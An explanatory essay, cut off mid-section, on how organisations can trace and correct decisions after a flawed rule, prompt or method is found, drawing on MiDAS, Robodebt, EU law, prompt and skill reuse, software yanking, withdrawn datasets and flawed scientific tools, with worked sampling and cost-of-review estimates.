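In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. When a claimant's details did not match an employer's records, MiDAS could treat the mismatch as fraud. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and counted a missing reply against them. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

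The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. It later re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 93%. It also reviewed findings in which staff had played some part, and nearly half of those were wrong too. That is a reason for caution when an organisation cites human review as proof that its decisions were sound. The state had returned about $21 million by the end of the review in 2017, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

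Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Robodebt would count them as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they were claiming, and demand money back. The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

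In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that a Robodebt debt based on averaged income was unlawful. The following May it announced it would cancel and refund about 470,000 debts. It did not recalculate them, although some of the people charged had presumably been overpaid. About 381,000 people had paid roughly A$750 million. The government also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in a class action. A royal commission later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

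| | Humanities grants | Michigan | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed rule | Cancel grants related "at all" to an undefined term, among other criteria | Treat mismatches and missing replies as fraud | Assume equal income in every fortnight |
| Decisions reopened | More than 1,400 | 22,427 fully automated findings, plus others involving staff | About 470,000 debts |
| Method | Undo all | Review each | Undo all |
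| Share reversed | All cancellation letters | 93% of the fully automated findings | All debts based on averaged income |
| Time from first decisions | 13 months to the ruling | Nearly 4 years to the end of the review | About 5 years to the first refunds |
| Money | No immediate payment | About $21 million returned, plus a $20 million settlement | About A$750 million returned, plus A$587 million in compensation |

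In each case the organisation could identify the people affected because it had sent them a letter or taken their money. The delay came from disputes over whether the rule was wrong and whether the organisation had to act. Better provenance records alone would not have settled those disputes, though they might have brought the evidence out sooner.

### Legal duties to correct and inform

Some duties in European law apply without a lawsuit. Under Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that corrects or erases someone's personal data must tell every recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the organisation must also say who the recipients are.

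If the complaints company operated in the EU and had passed a customer's false "invalid complaint" status to a retailer, Article 19 of the GDPR would require it to tell the retailer about the correction. This is close to tracing, but it covers only one step and only personal data. The retailer would have its own duties towards anyone it had told. A staffing plan based on totals and most computer code fall outside the rule. Article 19 also applies only after a correction, so the duty to look for mistakes comes instead from the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires reasonable steps to correct inaccurate personal data without delay.

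The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, meaning the company that developed the system or had it developed, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system.

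Article 20 therefore requires fixing the system and publishing a targeted notice, but not reopening decisions the system has already influenced. The general logging rule in Article 12 does not specifically require logs to record the prompt version, so a compliant log might not show which instruction produced an answer.

Six months is also short compared with the cases above. The government produced its ChatGPT spreadsheets more than eight months after cancelling the grants, and Michigan's review ended two years after the automated findings stopped. An organisation that kept its logs for only the minimum six months could delete them before anyone had proved the flaw.

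These AI Act duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 19 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

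### Cost, finality and people who relied on the decision

Reviewing decisions individually takes staff away from new cases, and the people waiting on those cases did nothing to cause the problem. Cancelling every decision avoids that work, but if Michigan had cancelled all 22,427 automated findings, it would also have cleared about 1,500 people whose fraud the review confirmed. That seems acceptable when 93% of the findings are wrong, but it would be much harder to justify if 3% were, so choosing between the two approaches requires an estimate of the error rate.

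Waiting also raises the cost of compensation, because people who have lived for years with a false debt have more harm to claim for than people who get a correction within a month. Australia's compensation payments come to more than three-quarters of the sum it had to return, though some of that reflects how officials behaved.

A second objection is that decisions must eventually become final. Legal systems set deadlines for challenging a decision so that people can rely on it, and an organisation that reopened old cases whenever it improved a prompt would never finish any. But deadlines are fair only if people have a real chance to meet them. When Michigan argued that claimants had sued too late, the state's supreme court held in 2019 that the time limit ran from when the agency took their money, not from when it sent a notice that many had never seen. Improving a prompt is also different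 from discovering that it was wrong, so the complaints company does not owe anyone a new decision just because version 9 of its prompt produces more polite writing than version 8.

Third parties are a harder problem, because reopening a decision can hurt those who relied on it in good faith. If the VA revived a cancelled contract, it might have to dismiss the supplier that had since taken over the work. If the NEH had given the money from cancelled grants to other scholars, reinstating the grants might have meant taking it back or finding new funds. McMahon prevented this in July 2025 with an interim order barring the agency from committing the money elsewhere while the case continued.

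An organisation can take the same precaution without a court, as soon as it suspects a flaw. The complaints company could postpone hiring under its staffing plan until it has re-sorted the 20,000 closed complaints. If it has already hired people, it should honour their contracts and change the next plan, but still reopen the customers' cases.

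## Can copies outside the organisation be found?

The governments in the grants, Michigan and Robodebt cases had records of the people affected, but someone who copies a prompt from a public web page leaves no such record. Whether a correction reaches that copy depends mainly on how the person reused the text.

A prompt or specification can be reused by reference, where each user's software fetches the current text from one shared place, or by copying, where someone pastes the text into their own files and may then edit it. Suppose 30 retailers adopt the complaints company's prompt. Twenty load it from the company's server whenever a complaint arrives, and ten have pasted version 7 into their own software. When the company replaces version 7 with version 8, the twenty get the correction with their next complaint. The other ten, which the company may not know about, keep closing complaints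 that lack an order number until someone tells them about the flaw.

### Instruction files in public projects

Within a single project, developers often have one instruction file refer to another instead of copying its text. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub, a site where developers publish code. About a quarter had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder, and 2,388 had both. In 1,722 of those, one file pointed to the other, so a developer had only one text to correct. Another 598 kept separate text in each file.

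Separate files can diverge. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different instruction files in the same project. In 16.1% of the pairs, an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed. In Dawarich, a location-history app, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different tools for checking JavaScript formatting. Some differences may be deliberate, since half of the pairs applied to different parts of a project.

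When a project has both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, a developer who corrects one file may also struggle to find the matching passage in the other. The two files covered nearly the same topics, with a median overlap of 0.929 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the overlap in their headings was only 0.273. Someone who fixes a section called "Running tests" could easily miss one called "Test commands".

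Few projects seem to copy whole instruction files from each other. Zarzycki found that 3.4% of projects with these files shared a paragraph, word for word, with the files of at least two other owners, and 1.0% had a near-duplicate of another owner's file. Shared text came more often from software that drafts the file for the developer. The opening line that Claude Code's drafting command produces appeared in 11.5% of projects. If that command proved flawed, Anthropic could correct it for new files, but existing files would not change.

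Some tools insert a block of their own text into a project's instruction file. Zarzycki found such blocks in 93 projects, including 44 from Next.js, a framework for building websites. A tool could presumably recognise and replace its own block the next time it runs, correcting that copy without anyone having to look for it.

Collections of prompts are harder to trace. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) examined 24,800 prompts in 92 projects created between 2021 and 2023. About 10% were exact duplicates, and only 5 of the 67 large collections credited any authors. Someone who found a mistake in one of the other collections would often not know whom to tell.

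Studies disagree about how often people update instruction files. In Zarzycki's census, 81.8% of projects had edited theirs after creating them. Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded change for 40.4% of files, and Xu and Wu cite company repositories where 73.8% of files were unedited. Differences between the samples explain much of the gap. Zarzycki read the full file histories of popular, active projects, while Shanto and colleagues used a dataset of changes proposed by AI agents, which omits edits that people made directly. Zarzycki's figure is therefore the better guide to popular projects, though not to private company code. An edit shows that someone maintains the file, but that person may never hear about a flaw in the text they copied.

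### Agent skills

An agent skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as editing spreadsheets. People often reuse skills by copying and changing them. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 public skills and found that 66.8% closely resembled at least one other. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. The sites that list skills do not track this reuse.

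Only 14.6% of the skills were exact duplicates, so searching for a hash of the flawed text would miss most of the related skills. Zhu and colleagues instead compared the description, prose and code of each skill separately, then combined the results into one score. In a test on 300 pairs, their program found 139 of the 150 true matches and wrongly matched 7 of the other 150 pairs. The 11 matches it missed had all been heavily rewritten.

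Two authors can write similar instructions independently, so a match does not prove copying. It also doesn't prove that both skills have the same flaw. Zhu and colleagues identified 938 skills that contained certain kinds of risky code and followed their similarity links to 6,376 related skills. Only 16% of the links led to a skill with the same kind of risky code. For a flawed prompt, it would make sense to search for the faulty sentence first, then use similarity to find reworded versions, which someone would have to read.

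Searching also works only on text that is still public, so nobody outside a company can search its private prompts. *SkillsBench* (2026) counted about 2 million skill listings, but its researchers could download only 767,430. The rest were deleted or private, had no source to download from, or failed to load. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that 21,800 skills listed on marketplaces had disappeared from the projects they came from. If the author deletes the original, people who copied it have nowhere to look for a correction.

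Many skills change little after their first weeks. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers 84,200 skills, leaving out those with the fewest edits. Even so, 58.5% had fewer than five changes after creation, and 83% of changes came within a week of the previous one. Some of these skills may have needed no further work. But if someone discovers a flaw six months later, there may be nobody left watching for corrections.

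Agents could also reuse skills by reference, fetching each one from an official collection whenever they need it. Amazon's cloud division, Google and other companies now publish such collections, according to *@skills* (2026). *@skills* also counts 54 folders where various agents look for their skills, so a program that updates installed copies has to know which folder each agent uses.

### How software registries withdraw a release

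Programmers have used references for decades. Most programs rely on packages, pieces of ready-made code that a build tool downloads from a public registry. Developers can ask for the newest compatible version or pin an exact one. Pinning keeps a program from changing unexpectedly, but corrections then do not arrive automatically.

Registries withdraw a faulty release in different ways. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, leaves it available and shows a warning. PyPI, the registry for Python, lets maintainers "yank" a release. Installers then ignore it unless a user has pinned that exact version, according to PyPI's *Yanking*. The Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking* gives the aim as preventing new uses while letting existing ones keep working. An installer should warn the user when it installs a yanked file and may include the maintainer's reason, according to the Python Enhancement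 Proposals.

Rust, another programming language, has a stricter system. Its build tool cannot select a yanked release for a new project, even if the developer asks for that exact version. But the tool also saves a "lock file" listing the versions used in the last successful build, and a project whose lock file lists a yanked release can keep using it. *An Empirical Study of Yanked Releases in the Rust Package Registry* (Li, Cogo and Bezemer, 2022) found that 9.6% of packages had yanked at least one release by October 2020, and that 46% of all packages had directly adopted a yanked release. Developers also yank releases for reasons other than defects, such as a misleading version number. They gave a reason in only 5.3% of packages with yanked releases, so many users could not tell whether they had a serious problem.

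Log4j, a package that Java programs use to keep logs, is the best-known example of a slow correction. In December 2021 its maintainers fixed Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. A year later, about one in four Log4j downloads still had the flaw, Cloud Wars reported. In 2025 the share was about 13%, or 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025). Sonatype runs the registry that these figures come from and sells tools for finding such flaws.

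Download counts can overstate the number of programs in use, because one company's build system may download the same old version thousands of times. Still, each of those downloads came nearly four years after a free fix was released for a flaw that had made headlines around the world. Sonatype's explanations include developers who never revisit a package once it works, and packages that arrive inside other packages without the developer choosing them. Prompts could have the same problem if an application loads a skill that in turn loads a pinned copy of another skill.

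Code pasted from websites has no version number to check. In 2017 Felix Fischer and colleagues searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. They found it in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those contained at least one insecure snippet. Correcting the answers on Stack Overflow would not have changed any of the apps.

| How someone reuses a prompt | What happens after a correction | What the publisher can do |
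|---|---|---|
| Fetches the current version | The next use is correct | Nothing more is needed for new outputs |
| Pins an exact version | The flaw stays until someone changes the pin | Show a warning when software fetches it |
| Pastes an exact copy in public | The flaw stays | Search for the faulty sentence |
| Pastes and rewrites it in public | The flaw may stay | Search for similar text and read the matches |
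| Pastes it into private files | The flaw stays | Contact known users or publish a notice |

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

AI datasets are more like prompts than software packages are, since researchers often download a dataset once, change it and share the result. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traced two collections of photos and video of people, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. The creators of these datasets had withdrawn them in April 2019, after critics objected to how the images were collected and how others were using them.

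The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two file-sharing and archive sites. Five datasets derived from it were also online, as were 20 GitHub projects offering models trained on it. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two derived datasets with its images remained available. In a 20% sample of the relevant papers, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times in 2020, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times.

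Most of this use did not involve the original files. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data, and at least 116 of them used a derived version. Removing the original therefore left the versions that most papers used still available. Later projects also often dropped the conditions attached to the original. The MS-Celeb-1M licence allowed only non-commercial research, but just 3 of the 21 projects that had released models trained on it repeated that restriction. A warning at the top of a prompt could disappear in the same way when someone copies only the part they need.

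Use may eventually fade. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues found. The two searches may have used different methods, so the true decline could be smaller.

A later case shows the limits of correcting a list of references. LAION-5B was a dataset of 5 billion image descriptions with links to the images. Its developers withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found that some links led to child sexual abuse material. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that they released a cleaned version in August 2024. Switching to the new list avoided the removed links but did not delete images that people had already downloaded. Another dataset, CommonPool, overlapped heavily with LAION-5B because both drew on the same archive of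 web pages. Its makers had not copied the LAION-5B list, so links removed from that list could remain in CommonPool.

Sometimes the host does not withdraw a doubtful dataset. Adrian Barnett and Alexander Gibson examined two health datasets on Kaggle, a data-sharing site owned by Google, and found no information about where the patient records came from. They identified 124 papers on medical prediction models built from the datasets, and 86 review articles that cited those papers, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Journals have retracted some of the papers. Kaggle said the datasets did not break its rules and kept them online. When challenged, one author defended using the data by citing 25 other articles that had used it.

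### A list of users or a better notice?

Product recalls offer a rough test of whether it helps to know who the users are. Governments register cars, so a manufacturer can write to each owner. In the 2010s, US owners had roughly 70% of recalled cars repaired, according to the federal road safety regulator. Makers of toys and household goods usually don't know who bought them. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission put the correction rate for recalled products already in consumers' hands at about 6%. The rate for all recalled products was higher, at 65%, because it included stock still held by manufacturers and shops, which are much easier to contact.

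Registration cannot explain the whole difference. A car is expensive, its owner keeps it for years and a fault can kill, whereas many people have thrown away a cheap toy before it is recalled. Still, judging by the figures, a well-written notice seems to achieve little if it never reaches the owner.

Users may not act even when they are contacted. When researchers emailed authors who had cited retracted papers, most did not correct their articles. The wording of the notice probably matters most at this stage. Microsoft said it had taken MS-Celeb-1M offline "because the research challenge is over", which gave researchers no reason to stop using their copies. Peng and colleagues think people kept using both withdrawn datasets partly because there was no clear statement.

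Each of these comparisons involves more than one difference, so they can't show exactly how much a list helps, but they do support keeping one. Registering users is easy when they first download a prompt and often impossible afterwards. But a list covers only the people who took the prompt directly, and the DukeMTMC papers show that many users can come through someone else's version.

### The risks of a single source

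Reuse by reference spreads mistakes as efficiently as corrections. If version 8 of the complaints prompt had a worse error than version 7, the twenty retailers that fetch the current version would all start using the flawed prompt at once, while the ten with pasted copies would be unaffected. Whoever controls the shared text can also change everyone's instructions, as the xAI employee who altered Grok's prompt in May 2025 did.

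Withdrawing a text centrally can cause damage too. When Rust developers yanked releases that other packages needed, some of those packages no longer had a working version to depend on. Li and colleagues counted 4,158 releases broken this way, or 1.4% of the total. A company whose customer service depends on a shared prompt might prefer a slightly flawed version to none.

*Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes limits on this kind of central power for prompts that public bodies share. Each prompt would have numbered releases and rules for reviewing changes. Participants could veto or quarantine a prompt and appeal against decisions, and logs would link every output to the prompt version that produced it. These rules would make it harder for one person to change everyone's prompt, but they could delay an urgent correction unless reviewers had a faster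 emergency procedure.

Another partial answer is staged release, where the publisher gives a new version to a small share of users first and extends it if nothing goes wrong. This works well for obvious failures like Grok's, but small losses of quality take many more cases to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the invented coding tool's drop in success rate from 80% to 77%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 2,900 tasks under each version. A large provider could collect that many quickly, but a firm with 30 tasks a day under each version would need more than three months. Both would also need a reliable way to tell whether a task had succeeded.

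Staging can also delay corrections, because most users keep the flawed version while the publisher tests the new one. If an earlier version was sound, the publisher can restore it for everyone immediately and stage only the replacement.

Pinning lets users control when their instructions change. A hospital, for example, could test version 8 on its own cases before adopting it. But someone has to keep checking for corrections, and the Log4j figures show that often nobody does. A pinned prompt is still easier to correct than a pasted one. If the hospital's software fetches version 7 by number from the publisher's server, the server can log which customers still use that version, and the publisher can contact them.

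## How many exposed outputs are wrong, and which are worth reviewing?

A publisher that finds every copy of a flawed prompt still does not know which outputs the flaw made wrong. Scientists have the same problem when a widely used method turns out to be faulty. In the three cases below, researchers could estimate how many papers had used or cited the method, but they had much more trouble establishing how many of those papers were wrong.

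### A chemistry script that depended on the operating system

Chemists often identify a molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which produces signals called chemical shifts. They calculate the shifts each candidate structure should produce, then choose the structure whose shifts best match their measurements. In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a guide to these calculations, with scripts for chemists who had little experience doing them.

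In summer 2019 Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi, used the scripts to check earlier work on compounds from cyanobacteria and got different values. Students then ran the code on their own computers and found that the result depended on the operating system, according to Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published*. One script had to match the shifts for each shape a molecule can take with a separate file containing that shape's energy. According to Chemistry World, the script could match them wrongly on systems that do not sort files by name. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts may have affected* reports that it gave correct results on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks but wrong ones on Ubuntu and macOS Mojave.

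By then 158 studies had cited the guide. The Hawaiʻi team published a corrected script and urged authors to recheck their results, because papers rarely mention the operating system. The team's own values were off by less than 1 part per million, but the error could be larger for other molecules. Rob Keyzers, a chemist in New Zealand who had cited the guide, told Vice that his group had not used the faulty script.

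Fu and Schneider (2020), in *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*, examined ten papers that the Hawaiʻi team had named as affected and concluded that six were not. Three cited the guide to justify a way of fitting calculated shifts to measured ones, two used only an earlier step, and one mentioned the guide as background. Keyzers co-wrote one of the two that used only an earlier step, which fits what he told reporters.

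The other four papers had used the guide to calculate shifts that supported their main findings. Even these may be correct, since the authors could have run the script on Windows. Only the authors could find out, and Fu and Schneider advised them to check.

### Brain scans and misidentified cells

Functional MRI (fMRI) scans show changes in brain activity. Software divides each scan into small cubes called voxels and keeps those whose signal passes a first threshold. It then tests whether neighbouring voxels form a cluster too large to be due to chance.

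Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested three widely used programs in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took scans of people at rest and ran 3 million analyses as if randomly chosen groups had been doing a task, so any activity the software found was a false positive. The programs should have found at least one false cluster in 5% of analyses, but with a loose first threshold of P = 0.01 they found one in 50% or more. The programs assumed that the similarity between nearby voxels fades with distance along a bell curve. *Cluster Failure Revisited* (2018) explains that this similarity extends much further in real scans, so chance alone can produce large clusters.

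The 2016 paper implied that the problem affected 40,000 studies, and the press repeated the number. Nichols soon regretted it, because it was an estimate of all fMRI research. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), he made a rough new estimate:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 ≈ 15,000

The first fraction is the share of studies with original data, the second is the share of those that corrected for testing many places in the brain at once, and the third is the share of the corrected studies that tested clusters. About 24% of the resulting 15,000 papers used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves roughly 3,500 with the severe problem. Nichols took these shares from literature samples that he called "perhaps fragile".

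He did not conclude that the 3,500 papers were wrong. A strong effect would probably survive a better test, while a weak one might be noise, so someone would have to examine each study. That is often impossible because few researchers had shared the full results or data needed for a new analysis. The journal at first declined to correct the 40,000 figure because it considered the change a matter of interpretation, not fact, but later agreed.

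Another 13,000 or so papers had used no correction for multiple tests. The new finding did not directly concern them, but Nichols advised reading them with particular suspicion. An organisation that reviews only the outputs exposed to a newly discovered flaw can likewise overlook unexposed outputs that are less reliable than the exposed ones.

Many reports also quoted a 70% false-positive rate. Few studies used the settings that produced it, and 10% to 20% was more typical for a common type of test, according to BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable*. The 70% is also the chance of at least one false positive, not the share of positives that are false, as Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) pointed out. To use invented numbers, if 100 studies each found four real clusters and 70 of them also found one false cluster, only 70 of the 470 clusters, or about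 15%, would be false.

Laboratories also share living cells, which are sometimes mislabeled. Researchers long described a cell line called KB as mouth cancer, although it consists of HeLa cells, which come from a cervical cancer. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, found 32,755 articles reporting research on misidentified cells and estimated that half a million other papers had cited them. They did not test each article's conclusions. Mislabeling may not affect a study that could have used any human cells, but a study of how mouth cancer responds to a drug needs mouth cancer cells.

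| Shared method | Exposed papers | Shown to be wrong | Who rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry script | 158 had cited the guide by October 2019, though not all used the script | None of the 10 that Fu and Schneider examined, though 4 were at risk | Fu and Schneider read the 10 papers, but only their authors could check the calculations |
| Brain-imaging software | About 15,000, including 3,500 with the severe problem | No count | Eklund and colleagues tested the software, not the published studies |
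| Misidentified cells | 32,755 | No count | Horbach and Halffman counted articles but did not repeat the research |

### Finding the uses that matter

Reviewers can save work by first setting aside the papers that the flaw could not have affected. Fu and Schneider propose doing this with keystone statements and keystone citations. A keystone statement is one that, if unreliable, would threaten the argument for a paper's main finding. A keystone citation supports such a statement, so citations for inspiration or criticism do not count.

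A keystone citation is riskier when it is the only source for a statement. Systematic reviews are usually fragile too, because they combine the results of all their studies. Fu and Schneider mention a review of vitamin K and bone fractures that needed a correction after three of its seven studies were retracted.

A cited paper may also be repeating a claim from earlier work. Fu and Schneider examined a paper on Alzheimer's disease in mice that used a protein as a marker of damage. It supported that choice by citing a paper that had not studied the protein and only summarised earlier work on it in the introduction. Checking the cited paper's own experiments would not show whether the marker was sound.

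Sorting citations this way takes expertise. Fu, who has a doctorate in chemistry, read the ten papers herself. Zheng, Fu and Schneider (2024), in *How does a piece of unreliable code impact its citing publications?*, turned her analysis into two questions that a non-expert can answer:

1. Do the authors show that they knew about the faulty script, for example by citing the correction?
2. If not, did they use the guide to support their main contribution?

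A paper is at risk only if the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. The first question relies on the presumption that anyone who cites the correction also used the corrected script, but someone could cite it and still run an old copy.

Experts can also disagree about how to classify a paper. *Dataset of 286 publications citing the 2014 Willoughby-Jansma-Hoye protocol*, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, records how Fu classified the 284 papers in English. A second chemist checked 77 of them and disagreed with Fu on principle about 9.

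Software could do some of this sorting. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing unreliability propagation in scientific digital libraries*, compared three methods. Their first priority was to miss no affected paper, their second to give reasons, and their third to clear every unaffected paper. Machine learning performed best, but keyword search gave concrete reasons that might persuade an author to act. None of these methods can find a paper that used the script without citing the guide.

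For an AI instruction, reviewers can similarly ask whether the faulty line could have changed each output. This would not narrow the search if the line limited answer length, since that could affect almost any answer. In the complaints example, it narrows the search to the 20,000 complaints without an order number, and reviewers can check a random sample of the other 180,000 to see whether they are as safe as they seem.

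### Estimating the damage from a sample

Suppose the company picks 400 of the 200,000 complaints at random, and staff decide where each should have gone without seeing where version 7 sent it. They then compare their decisions with version 7's and find that it made 24 mistakes.

| Complaints | In the sample | Wrong | Share wrong | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an order number | 40 | 22 | 55% | 11,000 of 20,000 |
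| With an order number | 360 | 2 | 0.6% | 1,000 of 180,000 |
| All | 400 | 24 | 6% | 12,000 of 200,000 |

Another sample would give a slightly different figure. To see how far off 6% might be, the company can look for every true error rate *p* that would make a result of 6% unsurprising. By convention, that means a result within 1.96 standard errors of *p*:

|0.06 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 400)

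Solving this gives a 95% interval of about 4.1% to 8.8%, or 8,100 to 17,500 complaints. The formula uses the sample size but not the total number of complaints, so a sample of 400 would be about as precise for 2 million complaints as for 200,000.

The company must choose the sample at random. If it looked only at complaints from customers who wrote again, it would probably overestimate the error rate, because people whose complaints it had wrongly closed have more reason to write again.

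The estimate also requires consistent judges. The two chemists differed on principle over 9 of 77 papers, or 12%, which is twice the error rate in this example. If staff disagreed as often about complaints, the estimate would depend heavily on who did the checking. Having two people judge each complaint would at least reveal the disagreements.

Version 8 would have made some of the 24 mistakes too, so not all of them count as damage. Suppose it would have made 4 of them, 2 on complaints without an order number and both of those on complaints with one. The flaw then caused 20 errors in the sample, which is 5%, or about 10,000 complaints overall. Without subtracting those 4, the company would blame version 7 for about 2,000 errors that a correct prompt would not have prevented. Similarly, a sound test for brain scans would still produce a false positive in 5% of analyses with no real effect,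 so if a faulty test does so in 20%, the fault accounts for 15 percentage points.

A person reviewing the complaints would also fix ordinary errors, which is useful. But version 8 will make ordinary errors at about the same rate when it sorts next month's complaints, so those errors are not a special reason to reopen these 200,000.

### When a review is worth its cost

The company should review a group of outputs when the damage rate times the harm prevented is greater than the cost of a review:

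*d* × *H* > *c*

Here *d* is the share of outputs that the flaw made wrong, *H* is the average harm prevented by correcting one wrong output, and *c* is the cost of reviewing one output. If a review costs $4 and correcting a wrong output prevents $150 of harm, reviewing is worthwhile when *d* is above 4/150, or about 2.7%.

Applied to all 200,000 complaints at once, the rule gives a misleading answer. The overall damage rate of 5% is above 2.7%, which suggests spending $800,000 to review everything. Separating the two groups shows that most of that money would be wasted:

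| Group | Cost of review | Errors found | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 without an order number | $80,000 | About 11,000 | About $7 |
| 180,000 with an order number | $720,000 | About 1,000 | About $720 |

Reviewing the first group would prevent about $1.5 million of harm, counting only the 10,000 errors that the flaw caused. In the second group, the company would spend $720 to find an error that does $150 of harm. That group's error rate is below the 2.7% threshold even if every error is attributed to the flaw. The sample contained only two errors from the group, so its true error rate is uncertain, but the whole 95% interval, from about 0.2% to 2.0%, is below the threshold.

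The company may have little idea whether $150 is right, but the decision does not depend on the exact figure. With half of the first group damaged, reviewing it is worthwhile if each correction prevents more than $8 of harm. Reviewing the second group is worthwhile only if each correction prevents more than about $720 of harm.

Reviews of other outputs can cost far more. A programmer's review of one piece of code might cost $100. If the damage rate is 3%, the size of the drop Anthropic measured on one test, each correction has to prevent more than about $3,300 of harm to justify the cost of review. That is plausible for code that handles payments, but not for a script that someone ran once and threw away.

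*H* covers only harm that a correction can still prevent, so delay lowers it. In the complaints example, some customers will replace a faulty product themselves and never seek a refund. The company should therefore start with cases where a correction can still prevent harm.

### Where the threshold can mislead

An average can hide rare but severe harm. Suppose 900 of the 180,000 complaints with an order number mention a fire or an injury, and mishandling one does an average of $50,000 in harm. At $4 per review, checking these 900 is worthwhile if more than one in 12,500 is wrong. At the group's error rate of 0.6%, about five of them are wrong. Staff can find the 900 with a keyword search and review them for $3,600, even though the group as a whole is not worth reviewing under the rule.

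Sampling can easily miss rare, severe errors. If none of the 400 complaints in the sample involved a severe error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 1,500 severe errors among the 200,000. The company therefore has to think about which errors would be most dangerous and search for them directly.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch 80%, the threshold rises from 2.7% to 3.3%. But the company should not adjust for this twice. If the staff who checked the sample also missed a fifth of the errors, 11,000 is already the number a similar review would find, and the true number is closer to 13,750.

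False alarms are a greater danger when few outputs are wrong. If reviewers mistakenly changed 1% of the correct results among the 180,000 complaints with an order number, they would introduce about 1,800 new errors while fixing at most 1,000 old ones. A full review would therefore leave customers worse off. In Michigan, where 93% of the automated fraud findings were wrong, reviewers had far fewer correct results to change by mistake.

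The organisation that pays for a review often does not suffer the harm. If the complaints company counted only its own losses, say $5 for each customer it annoyed, its threshold for review would be 80%. It would leave all 20,000 complaints closed, even though more than half of the results were wrong. The $150 has to include what the customers lose, but the company may have little reason to count their losses unless a law, a contract or public pressure gives it one.

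Scientists have a similar conflict of interest. An author who reruns an old calculation spends time and may have to correct a paper, while others get much of the benefit. Philip Williams, who led the Hawaiʻi team, told Vice that if his group had misidentified its compound, chemists hoping to test it as a cancer drug would have tried to make the wrong molecule.

Some people are also entitled to a correct decision whatever it costs. A customer with a legal right to a refund does not lose it because the company's sample found few errors among similar complaints. In the example, about 1,000 people with an order number got a wrong result, and their claim to a correction is as strong as that of people without an order number. For people with such a right, cost can reasonably affect only how soon the company reviews their case.

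The company could try to reach those 1,000 people by offering a free review to anyone who asks. Suppose 3,000 of the 180,000 customers accept, including half of those with a wrong result. About 17% of the reviewed results would then be wrong, and the reviews would cost $12,000, compared with $720,000 for reviewing everyone. The offer would miss some people with wrong results, so where the law requires the company to correct every case, it has to look for those people itself.

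## Can stored records or a re-run identify and repair the wrong outputs?

The complaints company now has 20,000 complaints worth reviewing and plans to sort them again with version 8. The plan assumes that a stored record lists what an output relied on, and that running the task again gives the right replacement. Both assumptions are safe for a spreadsheet, but two studies from late 2026 found that they failed in many cases for language models.

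### Asking a model what it relied on

Tracing depends on knowing which sources were enough by themselves to justify an item, which a log of what the model received does not show. The model can list these sources as it creates the item, but the list may be wrong.

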